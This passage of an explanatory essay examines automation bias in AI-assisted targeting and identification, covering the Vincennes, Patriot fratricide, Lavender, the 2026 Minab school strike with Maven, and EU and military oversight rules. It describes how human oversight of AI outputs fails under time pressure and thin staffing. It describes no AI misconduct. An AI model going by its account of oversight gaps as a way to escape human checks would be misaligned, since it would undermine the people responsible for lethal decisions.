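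The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports a narrower version. Aegis recorded accurately that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, but the crew had to work out from the readings what the aircraft was. Crew members misread the data rather than distrusting it, reporting that the aircraft was descending and taking it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. Fogarty concluded that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major role. The crew was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and had about seven minutes between the airliner's take-off and the missile launch.

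In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radar missile, and that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice at spotting false alarms. The board also found that the battery lacked some of the equipment and codes it needed to recognise friendly aircraft, and that the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. An operator who distrusted the classification would therefore have had little other information to check it against.

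A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted how many chances the Patriot system had to misclassify friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and came within view of Patriot batteries perhaps millions of times, while Iraq fired only a handful of ballistic missiles at defended areas. With so many encounters, even a tiny error rate could produce several alarms on friendly aircraft. The designers had also built the largely automatic procedure for heavy missile attacks, when hesitation is most dangerous. A firing threshold that is sensible during such an attack can be reckless when almost everything in the sky is friendly.

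### Two accounts of Lavender

Lavender is an Israeli system that helped the army choose people in Gaza as targets. In 2024, the magazine *+972* reported, based on interviews with Israeli intelligence officers, that staff often spent about 20 seconds on each person the system marked, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They did this even though the army had found that about a tenth of the markings were wrong. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to verify each target independently.

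Kahn and colleagues think the report that reviews lasted seconds was probably wrong. Citing a later *Washington Post* article, they attribute the use of Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. They mention the dispute only in a footnote and do not examine the evidence.

Different people are at fault in the two accounts. If analysts approved targets in seconds against their orders, they were letting the output replace their checking, and more time or training might have helped. If commanders decided that a 90% chance was enough, an analyst could follow the rules and still approve about 100 wrong targets in 1,000. Calling those errors automation bias would shift responsibility from the commanders to the analysts.

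Both accounts could also be true, since commanders who accept a certain error rate have less reason to give analysts time for checks. To settle the matter, an inquiry would need information that is not public: the threshold, the orders on verification, and records of how long analysts spent checking targets and how often they rejected them.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, but walls had separated it from the base for about a decade.

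The US military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System to combine intelligence and propose targets. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven uses Anthropic's Claude model to help rank targets, and that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier Maven exercise in which a 20-person army unit performed about as well as a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. A smaller staff means fewer people who might notice an outdated record.

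Several news organisations have traced the error to such a record. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and entered them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Like the caveat in the Dillon case, the note never reached the people who made the decision.

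It is less clear whether anyone trusted AI too much. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials who blamed the people who compile target lists and said that AI might have caught the mistake. In October, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had found that over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence and old imagery. The Pentagon has not released the investigation (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, The Straits Times).

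The two accounts may be compatible. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* summarizes a Bloomberg report that some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. People had made the wrong entry, and others may have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that it was sound, which would be an omission error. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the attack, Palantir built tools to look for such inconsistencies.

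The reports do not establish that AI caused the strike. Officials also said that an order for an overwhelming assault left less time to finalise targets, and that staff who work to protect civilians had been cut. Reviewers working without Maven, but with the same list and deadline, might have made the same mistake. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that nothing published so far shows an AI system deciding on its own to attack the school. The commander of US forces in the region said that humans make the final decisions, but his statement does not show how much they checked.

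### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of this bias. When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately verify the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities from this check where lawmakers consider it disproportionate, so the rule may not apply where a false match does the most harm.

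These duties do not apply yet. Amendments that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, including biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Act does not cover military systems.

Military commitments are looser. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy by October 2024. Under the declaration, states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". It is not legally binding and sets no standard for how well the training must work. The West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did, but nobody has shown that their training was the reason.

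Critics object that such rules assume people can oversee these systems if told to. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column reprinted in The Straits Times, points out that software can produce targets faster than people can examine them, and that people often trust machines despite warnings. It also uses Madeleine Clare Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a complex system fails, as the front of a car absorbs the impact of a crash.

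The experiments partly support this objection. A reminder of legal responsibility did not measurably increase checking in the hiring task, and people in the face-matching experiment abandoned correct answers in favor of the system's wrong ones. Lawmakers therefore cannot assume that human oversight will be good. But people caught some errors in nearly every experiment, and warnings sometimes helped, so the evidence does not show that oversight is useless.

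The two-person check depends less on awareness, but it has limits. Dillon's complaint cites error rates of about 30% for professional examiners on simulated face-recognition tasks. If 54 of 100 matches are right, and a single checker misjudges 30% of both the right and the wrong ones, about 38 right matches and 14 wrong ones would get through. If two such checkers err independently and both must confirm a match, about 26 right matches and four wrong ones would. The second checker removes most of the remaining false matches, but the police also lose more correct leads. If both checkers fall for the same lookalikes, the second one adds much less.

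Other rules, in Detroit and Indiana, forbid police to arrest someone based only on a facial recognition match and a photo line-up. Officers also need evidence that does not depend on the suspect's face, such as a record that places him near the crime. An officer can follow this rule without knowing anything about automation bias, and a judge can check compliance from the warrant application. For the judge to weigh the match itself, the application would also have to state the threshold, the size of the database and how many other candidates the search returned.
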